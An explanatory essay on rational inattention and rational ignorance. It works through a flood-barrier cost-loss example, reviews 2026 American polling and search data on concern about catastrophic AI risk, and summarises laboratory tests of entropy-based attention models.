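# Rational inattention and rational ignorance as reasons for ignoring catastrophic risks

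## What does it mean to ignore a danger for good reason?

Rational inattention is a theory from economics about how people choose what to learn when learning takes time and effort. Rational ignorance, an older idea from the study of elections, means staying uninformed because learning takes more time and effort than its likely benefit justifies. Both offer possible explanations for why people who could read about catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over advanced AI, often do not, and why people who do read about them often change nothing in their lives. This behavior is commonly attributed to denial, but one alternative explanation is that ignoring the danger serves the person's own purposes well enough, because attention takes effort, one person can rarely change the outcome, and a warning that alters no decision has no practical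 use.

### Four kinds of neglect

Neglecting a danger can mean not knowing about it, not thinking about it, not acting on it, or giving it low priority. In a town beside a river that sometimes floods, one resident moved in last month and has never heard of the floods. Her neighbour heard about them from the estate agent and has not thought of them since. Another man worries and checks the river level every morning, but has bought no protection. The family next to him would gladly buy a flood barrier after paying for the roof, the car and the school fees. A leaflet about the floods might inform the newcomer, but it would do nothing for the man who already checks the river.

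Kornhauser, in an essay on deliberate ignorance, finds the word "ignorance" similarly loose, since it can mean having no belief, holding an unjustified one, or disregarding a fact. The newcomer has no belief about the river, and her neighbour disregards a fact. The worried man is not ignorant in any of these senses, but he would still count as negligent in a survey of flood barriers.

### What a forecast is worth

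Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, describe the standard economic view that information has value only to the extent that it leads to better decisions. On this view, the value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice a person can make after learning it, minus the expected payoff of the best choice they can make without it. The expected payoff is the average payoff across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

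Suppose that a flood has a 5% chance of happening and would cost a household 1,000. A barrier costs 100 and prevents the whole loss. Without a forecast, the household does best not to buy the barrier, because its expected loss from flooding is only 50. With a perfect forecast, it would buy the barrier only when a flood was coming, which would reduce its expected cost to 5% of 100, or 5. The forecast is therefore worth 45.

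Even before the forecast arrives, the household justifiably neglects the flood in one sense. It knows about the flood and has thought about it, but does not act.

Meteorologists call this reasoning the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson writes C for the cost of protection and L for the loss. If p is the probability of the event, the expected expense is the smaller of C and pL without a forecast, and pC with a perfect one. A user should protect whenever p exceeds C/L, which is 10% for the household. The ratios Richardson collects from real trades are mostly low, including 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Very large losses lower the ratio further. If the flood would cost a million and the barrier still cost 100, the household should buy the barrier whenever the chance of a flood exceeds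 one in ten thousand.

The figure of 45 is the 5% chance that the forecast changes the household's decision, multiplied by the 900 saved when a barrier costing 100 prevents damage of 1,000. *Value of information*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, likewise explains the idea in terms of how likely the information is to change the decision and how much of an improvement the change would be.

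Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns against equating the value of information with the change in expected value on learning it, which reflects how good or bad the news is. When the household hears that a flood is coming, its expected loss of 50 becomes a certain outlay of 100, but the warning saves it 900 by prompting it to buy a barrier. The all-clear reduces its expected loss from 50 to nothing but has no practical value, because the household was not going to buy a barrier anyway.

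The value of a forecast also depends on how close the choice is between building the barrier and not building it. In the table, the barrier always costs 100 and a flood always causes a loss of 1,000. Only the chance of a flood varies.

| Chance of flood | Best choice without forecast | Expected cost without forecast | Expected cost with perfect forecast | Worth of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
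| 0.1% | Do not buy | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | Do not buy | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 10% | Either | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | Buy | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | Buy | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The forecast is worth most at the threshold of 10%, and next to nothing to a household that is nearly sure either way.

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and a mediocre one can be worth nothing. Suppose a siren sounds before 80% of floods but also in half of the years without one. Hearing it raises the chance of a flood from 5% to about 8%. This is evidence of danger, but the chance is still below the 10% needed to justify a barrier, so the household buys nothing whether the siren sounds or not. If the siren sounded in only 10% of years without a flood, a warning would raise the chance to about 30%, the household would buy a barrier after each warning, and the siren would be worth 26.5.

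Richardson's basic model simplifies by assuming a user who cares only about average expense over the long run, so it does not fit a person whom the flood would ruin. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, an article on decision analysis, gives two measures for people who mind risk: the gain in expected utility (a scale of how much outcomes matter to the person), and the most that the person should pay for the information. If the household treats the loss as equivalent to 3,000, it should buy the barrier at a 5% chance of flooding even without a forecast. The forecast is then worth 95, because it spares the household a needless purchase in 95% of cases.

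### Three reasons to leave it unread

So far the forecast has been free and effortless to use. Now suppose it has two hundred pages of hydrology, free to download, and the household would pay 60 to avoid the effort of reading them. The forecast is worth only 45 to the household, so it does better not to read it. This effort is the attention cost on which the economist Christopher Sims built the theory of rational inattention. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, stress that the obstacle is people's limited ability to process freely available information, not its price. In their model a person never spends effort telling apart two signals that would lead to the same action.

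Whether the forecast is worth the effort of reading depends on the chance of a flood. At 10%, the forecast is worth 90, and the household should read it. At 50%, it is worth 50, and the household should buy the barrier without reading the forecast. Someone can therefore have good reason to act on a danger without studying it further.

A person may also have good reason to ignore a danger because they have little influence over it, meaning that their action barely changes the probability or size of a shared catastrophe. Suppose a town of 1,000 households plans a common barrier instead of private ones. Each household stands to lose 1,000, and the council asks each for 100. One contribution raises the chance that the barrier holds by one in a thousand, so even a household that knew the flood was coming would reduce its expected loss by only 1. It therefore keeps its money whatever the forecast,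 which makes the forecast worth nothing to it, though the same forecast is worth 45,000 to the town as a whole. If the contribution cost only 0.5, the forecast would be worth 0.025 to the household. Anthony Downs similarly argued that voters stay uninformed because a single vote almost never decides an election.

If no barrier works and nothing else the household does depends on the flood, its expected loss is 50 both before and after the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing, even if it is free and takes no effort to read. The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose the household could pay 20 to have its furniture carried upstairs and save 200 of the damage. The forecast would then be worth 9. Moving the furniture is self-protection, which reduces the household's own loss but leaves the shared risk unchanged. Someone who is right that nothing can be done about the river may still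 have overlooked ways to reduce their own loss.

A better-written report helps with only one of these problems. If the report were two clear pages that took effort worth 10 to read, the household with a private barrier would have reason to read it. The household with a one-thousandth share in a common barrier would have no more influence than before, and the household without a working barrier would still have nothing it could do.

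### Refusing to know

A household may also leave the report unread because it cannot bear to think about the flood. Avoiding information because it would be painful or unwelcome is called defensive avoidance. An outside observer could not tell this household from one that left the report unread because two hundred pages was too long.

Golman and colleagues call avoidance "active" only if it meets two conditions. The person must know that the information exists, and must either have free access to it or be willing to turn it down even if it were free. The newcomer who has never heard of the floods fails the first condition. Rational inattention does not qualify either, because attending to one thing always takes attention from another. Motives can be hard to separate. Someone who forgoes an expensive medical test may mind the price, the result, or both, and Golman and colleagues observe that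 the price may even be a pretext. The clearest behavioural sign of active avoidance is therefore refusing information that one knows is available and free. In one experiment, 16% of participants were even willing to forgo $10 to avoid the result of a test for a sexually transmitted herpes virus.

The three practical reasons do not predict such avoidance. If a free forecast is worth nothing to a household, the household has no reason to open it or to avoid it.

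There are exceptions, such as bargaining, where ignorance can be a strategic advantage. Neth describes a subtler one in *Rational Aversion to Information*. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility should always accept free and relevant information, but this argument assumes that the person is certain to revise their beliefs correctly. Without that certainty, rationality can require refusing the information. In the example of the siren with frequent false alarms, a household that knows it will panic and buy a barrier at every alarm has a sound reason to disconnect the siren, because its expected cost is 61.5 if it hears the siren and 50 if it never does.

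People may also ignore a danger both because they are powerless to prevent it and to defend themselves against fear. Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018) report in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages* that writers on frightening messages have held since the 1950s that people who see no effective way to remove a danger reduce their fear through defensive reactions. The household without a working barrier is in that position, so it may ignore the forecast both because it cannot act on the information and because the forecast is frightening.

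Researchers also have trouble telling a defence from a correct belief. When Dillard and colleagues surveyed 849 people in the United States during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Dallas, they left out questions on denial because a respondent who saw virtually no chance of catching Ebola was right. They did measure fatalism, which they define as accepting that a risk exists but believing that nothing can be done about it, though for some dangers that belief is correct.

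### Rational, accurate and excusable

"Rational" here means serving a person's goals, given what that person believes. The goals need not be selfish, and whether it is rational to ignore a danger depends on what they are. For a resident who counts her neighbours' losses as heavily as her own, contributing 100 to the common barrier averts an expected loss of 1,000 whenever a flood is coming, so the forecast is again worth 45 to her.

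A practical reason for not looking also gives the household no evidence about the river. A household that sensibly skips the report may wrongly believe that floods are impossible and have no practical reason to find out. It is entitled to say only that it has not looked. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that their model does not need people to start from correct beliefs, but that mistaken beliefs then also misdirect attention, which can make them more harmful. Suppose that the household puts the chance of a flood at 0.1% when it is really 5%. Reasoning correctly from that belief, it will value the forecast at 0.9, refuse to spend 10 on reading it, and so give up a net gain of 35.

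Rational inattention does not require people to calculate what deserves their attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues present it as an "as-if" model, in which people may have learned what to attend to from experience or found it by chance. They expect the model to fit repeated decisions best and sudden one-time decisions less well. A driver knows where to look for traffic signs, but hardly knows what to look at when the car in front punctures a tyre and spins out of control. This is a serious difficulty for applying the model to catastrophes, because people get little practice with them.

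Roulston and Smith note in *The boy who cried wolf* that the cost-loss model specifies how users should respond to a forecast, not how they do respond. They add a compliance rate, the probability that someone acts on a warning. If the household acts on only half of its perfect warnings, their value drops from 45 to 22.5.

Good reasons of this kind are not moral excuses either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses John, a new employee at a fitness centre, who presses a button he takes for a light switch, starts a treadmill, and breaks a woman's arm. He did not know what the button did, but he may have thrown away the operating booklet unread or walked past the warning sign. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a step a "benighting act", an act by which a person causes their own later ignorance. Most philosophers hold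 that ignorance for which a person is to blame does not fully excuse what follows from it. The booklet may well have been long and dull, which would explain why John did not read it but would not make the injury any less his fault.

Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when a person is to blame for not finding out. Volitionists blame people only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better, while attributionists blame them whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Suppose that the household keeps an oil tank in the garden, which a flood would empty into the neighbour's well, and that it skips the report because reading it would cost 60. A volitionist would blame the household only if it realised that it ought to check, whereas an attributionist would blame it because it never considered the neighbour's water.

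## How much do people neglect the risk from AI?

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most of the evidence on whether people neglect this risk comes from polls of Americans, which measure worries and priorities much better than they measure what people know, think about or do.

### Concern

The most direct figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September. In it, 38% of adults said they were very concerned about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all, while 2% had no answer. These answers don't show how many people had thought about the danger before the interview, because the question itself raised the possibility.

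A worried answer also has no consequences for the respondent. Since the question was whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly claim to be concerned. Such concern is sensible when the possible loss is very large, but it means that the 73% figure doesn't measure how many Americans expect a catastrophe. Respondents to the same poll also feared different catastrophes, with 52% more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

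Many Americans also want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late September, 64% thought that AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten also wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, which suggests that people were not worried only about jobs or electricity bills. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, though respondents did not have to give anything up by saying so.

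Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, so that the result would not depend on one poll's wording, and left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, whose samples can mislead. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the gap depended on the answers available. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. In Pew's surveys, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked the question, and by more than five to one by June 2026.

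Those questions are about AI in general. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports on extinction in particular. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Roser would have excluded YouGov's polling because its panel consists of volunteers, but that weakness matters less when the same pollster repeats a question than when a single poll is the only evidence.

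This is a real change from what campaigners saw a year earlier. In November 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found no strong evidence of growing public concern about extinction, and found that concern about losing control of AI was steady at about 60% across several polls. That figure isn't directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, because the questions differ. Quinnipiac's survey also followed well-publicised warnings about rogue AI agents, and some of the worry may fade with the news.

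Americans are also more worried than most people. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup's own report, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries. People can feel positive about AI and still fear a catastrophe, but the American figures should not be treated as representative of the world.

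### Priority

Polls about priorities measure concern about AI relative to other problems, so a low rank doesn't show that people are unconcerned. Someone can be very worried about AI and still worry more about the rent. If everyone in a country ranked AI second among its problems, nobody would name it in a poll asking for the single most important one.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents rated AI as a less important problem than unemployment, war, mental health and climate change. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach, who works at the foundation, and his colleagues infer that people see AI as one part of a wider set of pressures on their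 lives. If so, the ranking partly reflects how pollsters divide up the list, since someone who expects AI to take their job might well choose "unemployment".

AI still ranked low in American polls from 2026. In Gallup's survey before the November congressional elections, voters gave most importance to the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). Half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and half said the same of healthcare (Khatib, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*, 2026). AP-NORC also found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

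A list of issues may prompt people to pick ones they would not have thought of, so open questions are a useful check. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters in May to name the most important issue in their own words, 28% named the economy, 24% Iran, foreign policy or war, and 15% politics. That left about a third for everything else, including AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues, while 93% thought inflation and the cost of living would be.

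Another weakness of election polls as evidence of neglect is that voters who care about AI have little reason to vote on it if the parties seem equally good or bad on the subject. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could be trusted to do a good job. People in that last group could be seriously worried about AI and still find that it doesn't help them decide how to vote.

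### Attention

Search data are a better guide than polls to whether people seek information about AI risk on their own, because searching takes a little effort and no pollster prompts it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" grew from August 2021 to September 2025, but from a very low base. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Bletchley Park summit, an international meeting of governments on AI safety that November, had little effect on these searches.

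Searches for "AI extinction" reached a smaller peak in August 2025, when news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and its link to a chatbot set off a large rise in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation", which had stayed near zero through all the earlier warnings about extinction, rose at the same time. The coverage of Raine's death apparently did more to interest the public in regulating AI than those warnings had.

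"Near zero" may understate people's interest, however. Google Trends, the source of these data, does not publish the number of searches. It scales each term against the highest point on the chart, so a modest but steady interest in regulation can appear close to zero if the chart also includes a sudden spike. People also learn about AI from television, videos, friends and chatbots, and those who do search may use other words. Trippenbach and colleagues call the measure illustrative but limited. Their series ends a year before the Quinnipiac poll, so it cannot show whether people who became more worried in 2026 also began to read more.

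It is harder still to establish what people know about the risk. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, reports that Americans have become both more familiar with AI and more negative about it. But someone may use a chatbot every day without having heard the argument that a capable system might resist correction, or the replies to that argument. A survey of this knowledge would have to test whether people recognise the arguments, for instance by mixing real ones with plausible invented ones. Asking people whether they are worried cannot measure it, since their worry may come from a film.

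### Action

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They infer this from polls and search data, and recommend that later research use firmer measures, such as donations to civil-society groups and membership of them. Their inference is plausible, but it does not establish what share of people have acted. That share would also need a comparison, because few people write to a legislator about anything. If one in fifty people worried about AI had written to a legislator about it, that would look like neglect or unusual commitment depending on how many had written about, say, health care.

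Some people do act. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. In a poll cited by EconoTimes, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, though their opposition may have nothing to do with extinction.

The most detailed evidence on what might move people to act comes from a test of messages that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They recruited 1,063 Americans through online panels and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The test used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, so they saw each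 message a little over three times on average. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the participant chose the most and least persuasive, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. A message scored zero if participants chose it as most persuasive and least persuasive equally often.

Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk had the lowest average score, below inequality and mental health, while weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the weakest theme in every group.

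The method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one persuasive, but it measures only how persuasive the messages are relative to each other. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages still has to pick one as the least persuasive, and so does someone who found none of them persuasive. The low score for extinction therefore doesn't show whether messages about it persuade many people, a few or nobody.

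Three messages are also a small sample of what people might say on a theme. A single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Weapons of mass destruction could also kill on a catastrophic scale, so the result counts against these particular messages about extinction more than against catastrophe as a subject. Choosing a message in a survey is also very different from writing to a representative.

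Even so, the number of people who hold each worry does not easily explain the order. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Far more people are concerned about human survival, at least when a pollster raises it. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages partly to people avoiding thoughts of death, but their test did not measure avoidance.

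Their focus groups complicate the success of the jobs messages. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Retraining is a form of self-protection that may save one person's income without changing the development of AI, and a measure of political action would not count it.

### What is left to explain

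By late 2026, most Americans were no longer unconcerned about catastrophic risk from AI or unwilling to see the government act on it. A large majority, when asked, do not dismiss the danger, so an explanation of why the American public dismisses it would not fit most Americans. Concern about extinction has risen among liberals since 2023, though not among conservatives, and people in much of the world still view AI favourably.

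At least in the United States, people still give the risk from AI low priority, even though they have become more concerned about it. Good evidence that people pay it little attention extends only to September 2025, and it is a reasonable guess, based mostly on indirect evidence, that they do little about it. We therefore mainly need to explain why a person can call the end of humanity a serious concern, favour strict rules to prevent it, and still give more weight to prices and health care when choosing how to vote. In the town by the river, this person would be more like the family that plans to buy a barrier after paying for the roof than the newcomer who has never heard of the floods.

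## When is it rational to leave a danger unexamined?

The household by the river had to choose between reading two hundred pages of hydrology and reading nothing, but most people would find the flood map, read the paragraph about their own street and put the report away. Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, set out in papers from 1998 onwards, covers this partial reading as well as the two extremes. In the theory, people choose how much to learn, including nothing, so it gives exact conditions under which someone does best not to look at all.

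### Measuring attention

Sims's theory requires a measure of how much information a person has processed. Maćkowiak and colleagues write that he took one from the mathematics of communication, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the chance of a flood, the entropy in nats is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain either way and highest at 50%, where it is 0.69 nats, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. A household that puts the chance of a flood at 5% is nearly sure that no flood will come, so its entropy is only 0.199 nats.

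Mutual information is the average amount by which a source of information reduces entropy. A perfect forecast removes all 0.199 nats. The siren with frequent false alarms raises the household's estimate to 7.8% when it sounds and lowers it to 2.1% when it stays silent. The average entropy after listening is 0.189 nats, so this siren removes only about 0.009. The table compares it with the more reliable siren and the perfect forecast.

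| Source | Chance of a flood after a warning | Chance after no warning | Information (nats) | Worth to the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren, false alarms in 50% of dry years | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.009 | 0 |
| Siren, false alarms in 10% of dry years | 30% | 1.2% | 0.062 | 26.5 |
| Perfect forecast | 100% | 0% | 0.199 | 45 |

Mutual information measures how much a person learns, whether or not it is useful, so the first siren conveys a little information even though that information is worth nothing.

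### Payoff minus effort

In the most common version of the theory, a person maximises the expected payoff minus λ times the information processed. λ (lambda) is the amount of payoff the person would give up to avoid processing one nat, a unit of information. It might be low for a hydrologist and high for a tired parent.

Suppose λ is 500 for the household. Absorbing a perfect forecast would then take effort worth 99, but the forecast is worth only 45. If the household had to absorb all of the forecast or none of it, it would absorb it only if λ were below about 227. But it can also absorb less information and choose which mistakes to risk.

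The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 how such a person behaves. Their rule gives the probability that the person chooses option a when the true state of the world is s:

P(a in state s) = P(a) × exp(u(a, s)/λ) ÷ the sum of P(b) × exp(u(b, s)/λ) over all options b

Here u is the payoff, exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and P(a) is how often the person chooses the option overall. P(a) reflects what the person believed before looking, and the exponential term shifts the choice towards the option with the highest payoff in the actual state. The person almost always chooses that option when λ is small, because the payoffs dominate, but mostly does what seemed best beforehand when λ is large.

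Under the rule, a household with a 5% chance of a flood and a λ of 500 buys the barrier in 37% of the years when a flood is coming and in 7% of the years when none is. It processes only 0.016 nats of information, less than a tenth of what a perfect forecast contains. This effort is equivalent to an expense of 8.1 and reduces the household's expected expense from 50 to 40.4, so the net gain is a little over 1.5. A brief look at the report is therefore barely worth the effort, and reading all of it is not worthwhile. If λ were 100, the household would buy the barrier before more than 99% of floods and in only 3% of the other years.

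### The two thresholds

If the household never buys the barrier, P(barrier) is zero, and the rule gives a zero probability of buying it in every state, whatever the payoffs. Ignoring an option therefore always satisfies the rule, even when doing so is a mistake.

*Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2018) gives the missing condition. It is simplest for someone who always does the same thing and wonders whether to consider one alternative. The alternative's advantage in each state of the world is its payoff minus the payoff of the usual choice. If the average of exp(advantage/λ) across the states, weighted by their probabilities, is at most 1, the person should never consider the alternative and has nothing to gain from finding out which state is true.

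The exponential gives extra weight to states in which the alternative is much better. Someone who investigates can take the alternative in those states and avoid it in the others, so an option can be worth investigating even if it would be a bad choice on average.

Now apply the condition to one danger. Let p be its probability, c the cost of preparing, and B the loss that preparing averts if the disaster strikes. For someone who never prepares, the advantage of preparing is B − c in a disaster and −c otherwise. They should go on ignoring the danger if

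p × exp((B − c)/λ) + (1 − p) × exp(−c/λ) ≤ 1.

Multiplying both sides by exp(c/λ) gives

p × exp(B/λ) + 1 − p ≤ exp(c/λ),

and solving for p gives the lower threshold:

p ≤ (exp(c/λ) − 1) ÷ (exp(B/λ) − 1).

For someone who always prepares, the alternative is to do nothing, so the advantages change sign. This person should never consider leaving off the preparations if

p × exp(−(B − c)/λ) + (1 − p) × exp(c/λ) ≤ 1.

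Multiplying by exp(−c/λ) and solving for p as before gives the upper threshold:

p ≥ (1 − exp(−c/λ)) ÷ (1 − exp(−B/λ)).

Attention pays only between the two. For the flood barrier, with c at 100 and B at 1,000, the thresholds are as follows.

| Attention cost per nat (λ) | Never look, never prepare at or below | Prepare without looking at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008% | 63% |
| 200 | 0.44% | 40% |
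| 500 | 3.5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 15% |

As attention becomes more difficult (a higher λ), both thresholds approach 10%, the point at which a household with no forecast should start buying barriers. A household facing a 5% chance stops checking once λ exceeds about 730. Difficulty can also lead a household to prepare without checking. At a 20% chance, a household with a λ of 500 checks before buying, while one with a λ of 1,000 buys the barrier without checking.

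People who do look end up with a belief at one of the two thresholds. With a λ of 500, the household that starts at 5% learns just enough to move its estimate either down to 3.5%, and buys nothing, or up to 21%, and buys the barrier. A neighbour who starts at 2% is already more confident that no flood is coming than the first household will be after reading the report and deciding against a barrier.

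Real preparations vary by degree. A barrier, for example, can be higher or lower. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, derives the same rule and condition using a different mathematical method and extends them to such choices.

### The loss a person can avert

B is the loss that preparing averts, which may be much smaller than the total loss from the disaster. If B is below c, preparing would be a waste even if the disaster were certain. The lower threshold is then above 100%, so attention is not worthwhile at any probability, however little effort it takes.

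The household that the council asked to help pay for a common barrier was in this position, because its contribution would have brought it a benefit (B) of 1 at a cost (c) of 100. Even a flood that destroyed the whole town would not have changed that comparison. If the contribution had cost only 0.5, examining the danger could have been worthwhile in principle, but for a household with a λ of 500, only if the chance of a flood was between 49.975% and 50.025%. A single vote, like a single household's contribution, usually has little influence on the outcome.

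The result is very different when B is large and information is cheap. Suppose the barrier still costs 100 but prevents a loss of 10,000. With a λ of 500, the lower threshold drops from 3.5% to less than one in two billion. For someone who could protect themselves so well and so cheaply, even a very unlikely danger would almost always be worth at least a brief look.

The figure of one in two billion is too small to take literally, and it results from using entropy to measure information. If the chance of this larger flood were one in a million, a perfect forecast would convey only 0.000015 nats. At a λ of 500, absorbing the forecast would cost 0.0074 and its value would be 0.0099, so reading it would be worthwhile. The cost is so low because entropy measures average surprise, and someone who checks for a one-in-a-million flood is almost never surprised. But opening a report and finding the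 right page takes the same few minutes however unlikely the flood is.

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Processing* (Caplin and Dean, 2013) summarises a related criticism by the economist Michael Woodford. Under the entropy measure, attending to rare events takes little information processing on average, so the measure does not imply that people will attend less to them. This conflicts with experimental results from 1977.

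If opening the report takes a fixed effort worth 1, the lower threshold rises to about one in six thousand. This figure is more believable and still far below the 1% at which the household would buy this barrier without any information. The range of probabilities at which neglect is rational remains small, though its size depends heavily on how one models the effort.

### What people do in the laboratory

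Someone who misses a warning may have been careless, or may have judged correctly that looking harder was not worth it. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test that identifies every pattern of mistakes consistent with rational attention, without assuming how much effort attention takes. To pass, people must choose what is best given what they have learned, and must not be able to raise their total payoff by swapping the attention they give to one problem with the attention they give to another.

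Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, applied this test to students in New York. Each question showed 100 red and blue balls on a screen, and the student had to judge, for example, whether 49 or 51 were red. The students knew the odds in advance and had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. They also could not leave early by hurrying, because they had to stay in the laboratory until everyone had finished.

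In the experiment on rewards, 52 students answered 50 questions at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The choices of 81% of the students showed no statistically significant violation of either part of Caplin and Dean's test. But some students did little better than guess at any reward level, while others were almost always right even for 5 points.

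The result also counts against an early version of Sims's theory, in which people's capacity for processing information is fixed, even when the stakes rise.

People also seem to direct more attention to distinctions that carry larger rewards. In their 2013 draft, Caplin and Dean describe an experiment in which 24 students might see 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. When the reward for telling 29 from 31 rose from $1 to $10, while the reward for telling 69 from 71 stayed at $1, accuracy on the first pair rose from 67% to 77%. Raising the reward for the second pair instead increased accuracy on it from 63% to 68%, which could be due to chance.

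Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments tested whether adding an option could lead people to seek information. The 28 participants could take a safe payment of 50 points or a second option that paid slightly more if 51 balls were red and clearly less if 49 were, so few had reason to count the balls. Dean and Neligh then added a third option worth 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. When 51 were red, the share choosing the second option rose from 28% to 56%, though its payoffs had not changed. The third option had made counting worthwhile, and people who counted found that the second option was better. Similarly, an offer of cheap flood insurance might lead a household to study the flood map and then buy a barrier.

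The results so far fit the general idea that people weigh the benefit of attention against its cost, but they fit the entropy measure badly. Under the Matějka–McKay rule, 67% accuracy for a reward of 5 points implies a λ of about 7 points, and the same λ implies almost perfect accuracy for 95 points. Actual accuracy for 95 points was 75%. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that averaging over people with different attention costs could produce a shortfall like this, so they compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the entropy measure implied, and in 8 it rose significantly more.

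Entropy also doesn't reflect how similar two situations are. In a fourth experiment, with 23 students, the number of red balls could take up to 20 values, and the reward depended only on whether it was above 50. Each extra ball away from an even split raised the chance of a correct answer by about three percentage points, whereas under the entropy measure people should make as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51. A danger that closely resembles normal conditions is therefore likely to require more attention than its entropy suggests.

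The published version, *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), likewise supports rational inattention in general but rejects costs proportional to Shannon's measure. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) list the same two failures and the problem of rare events, but still find the measure useful as an ideal because it describes someone who attends only to differences that affect payoffs.

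These failures matter for large dangers because the threshold of one in two billion depends on attention responding very strongly to the stakes, and the students' attention responded weakly. If people react to catastrophic stakes in the same way, they will neglect more than the formula allows. It is harder to settle whether that neglect is rational. One could choose another cost function that fits the students' behaviour, as Dean and Neligh do, and call the result rational. But a theory that allows any cost function can accommodate almost any single case of neglect, so it can be tested only by observing the same people facing several different stakes.

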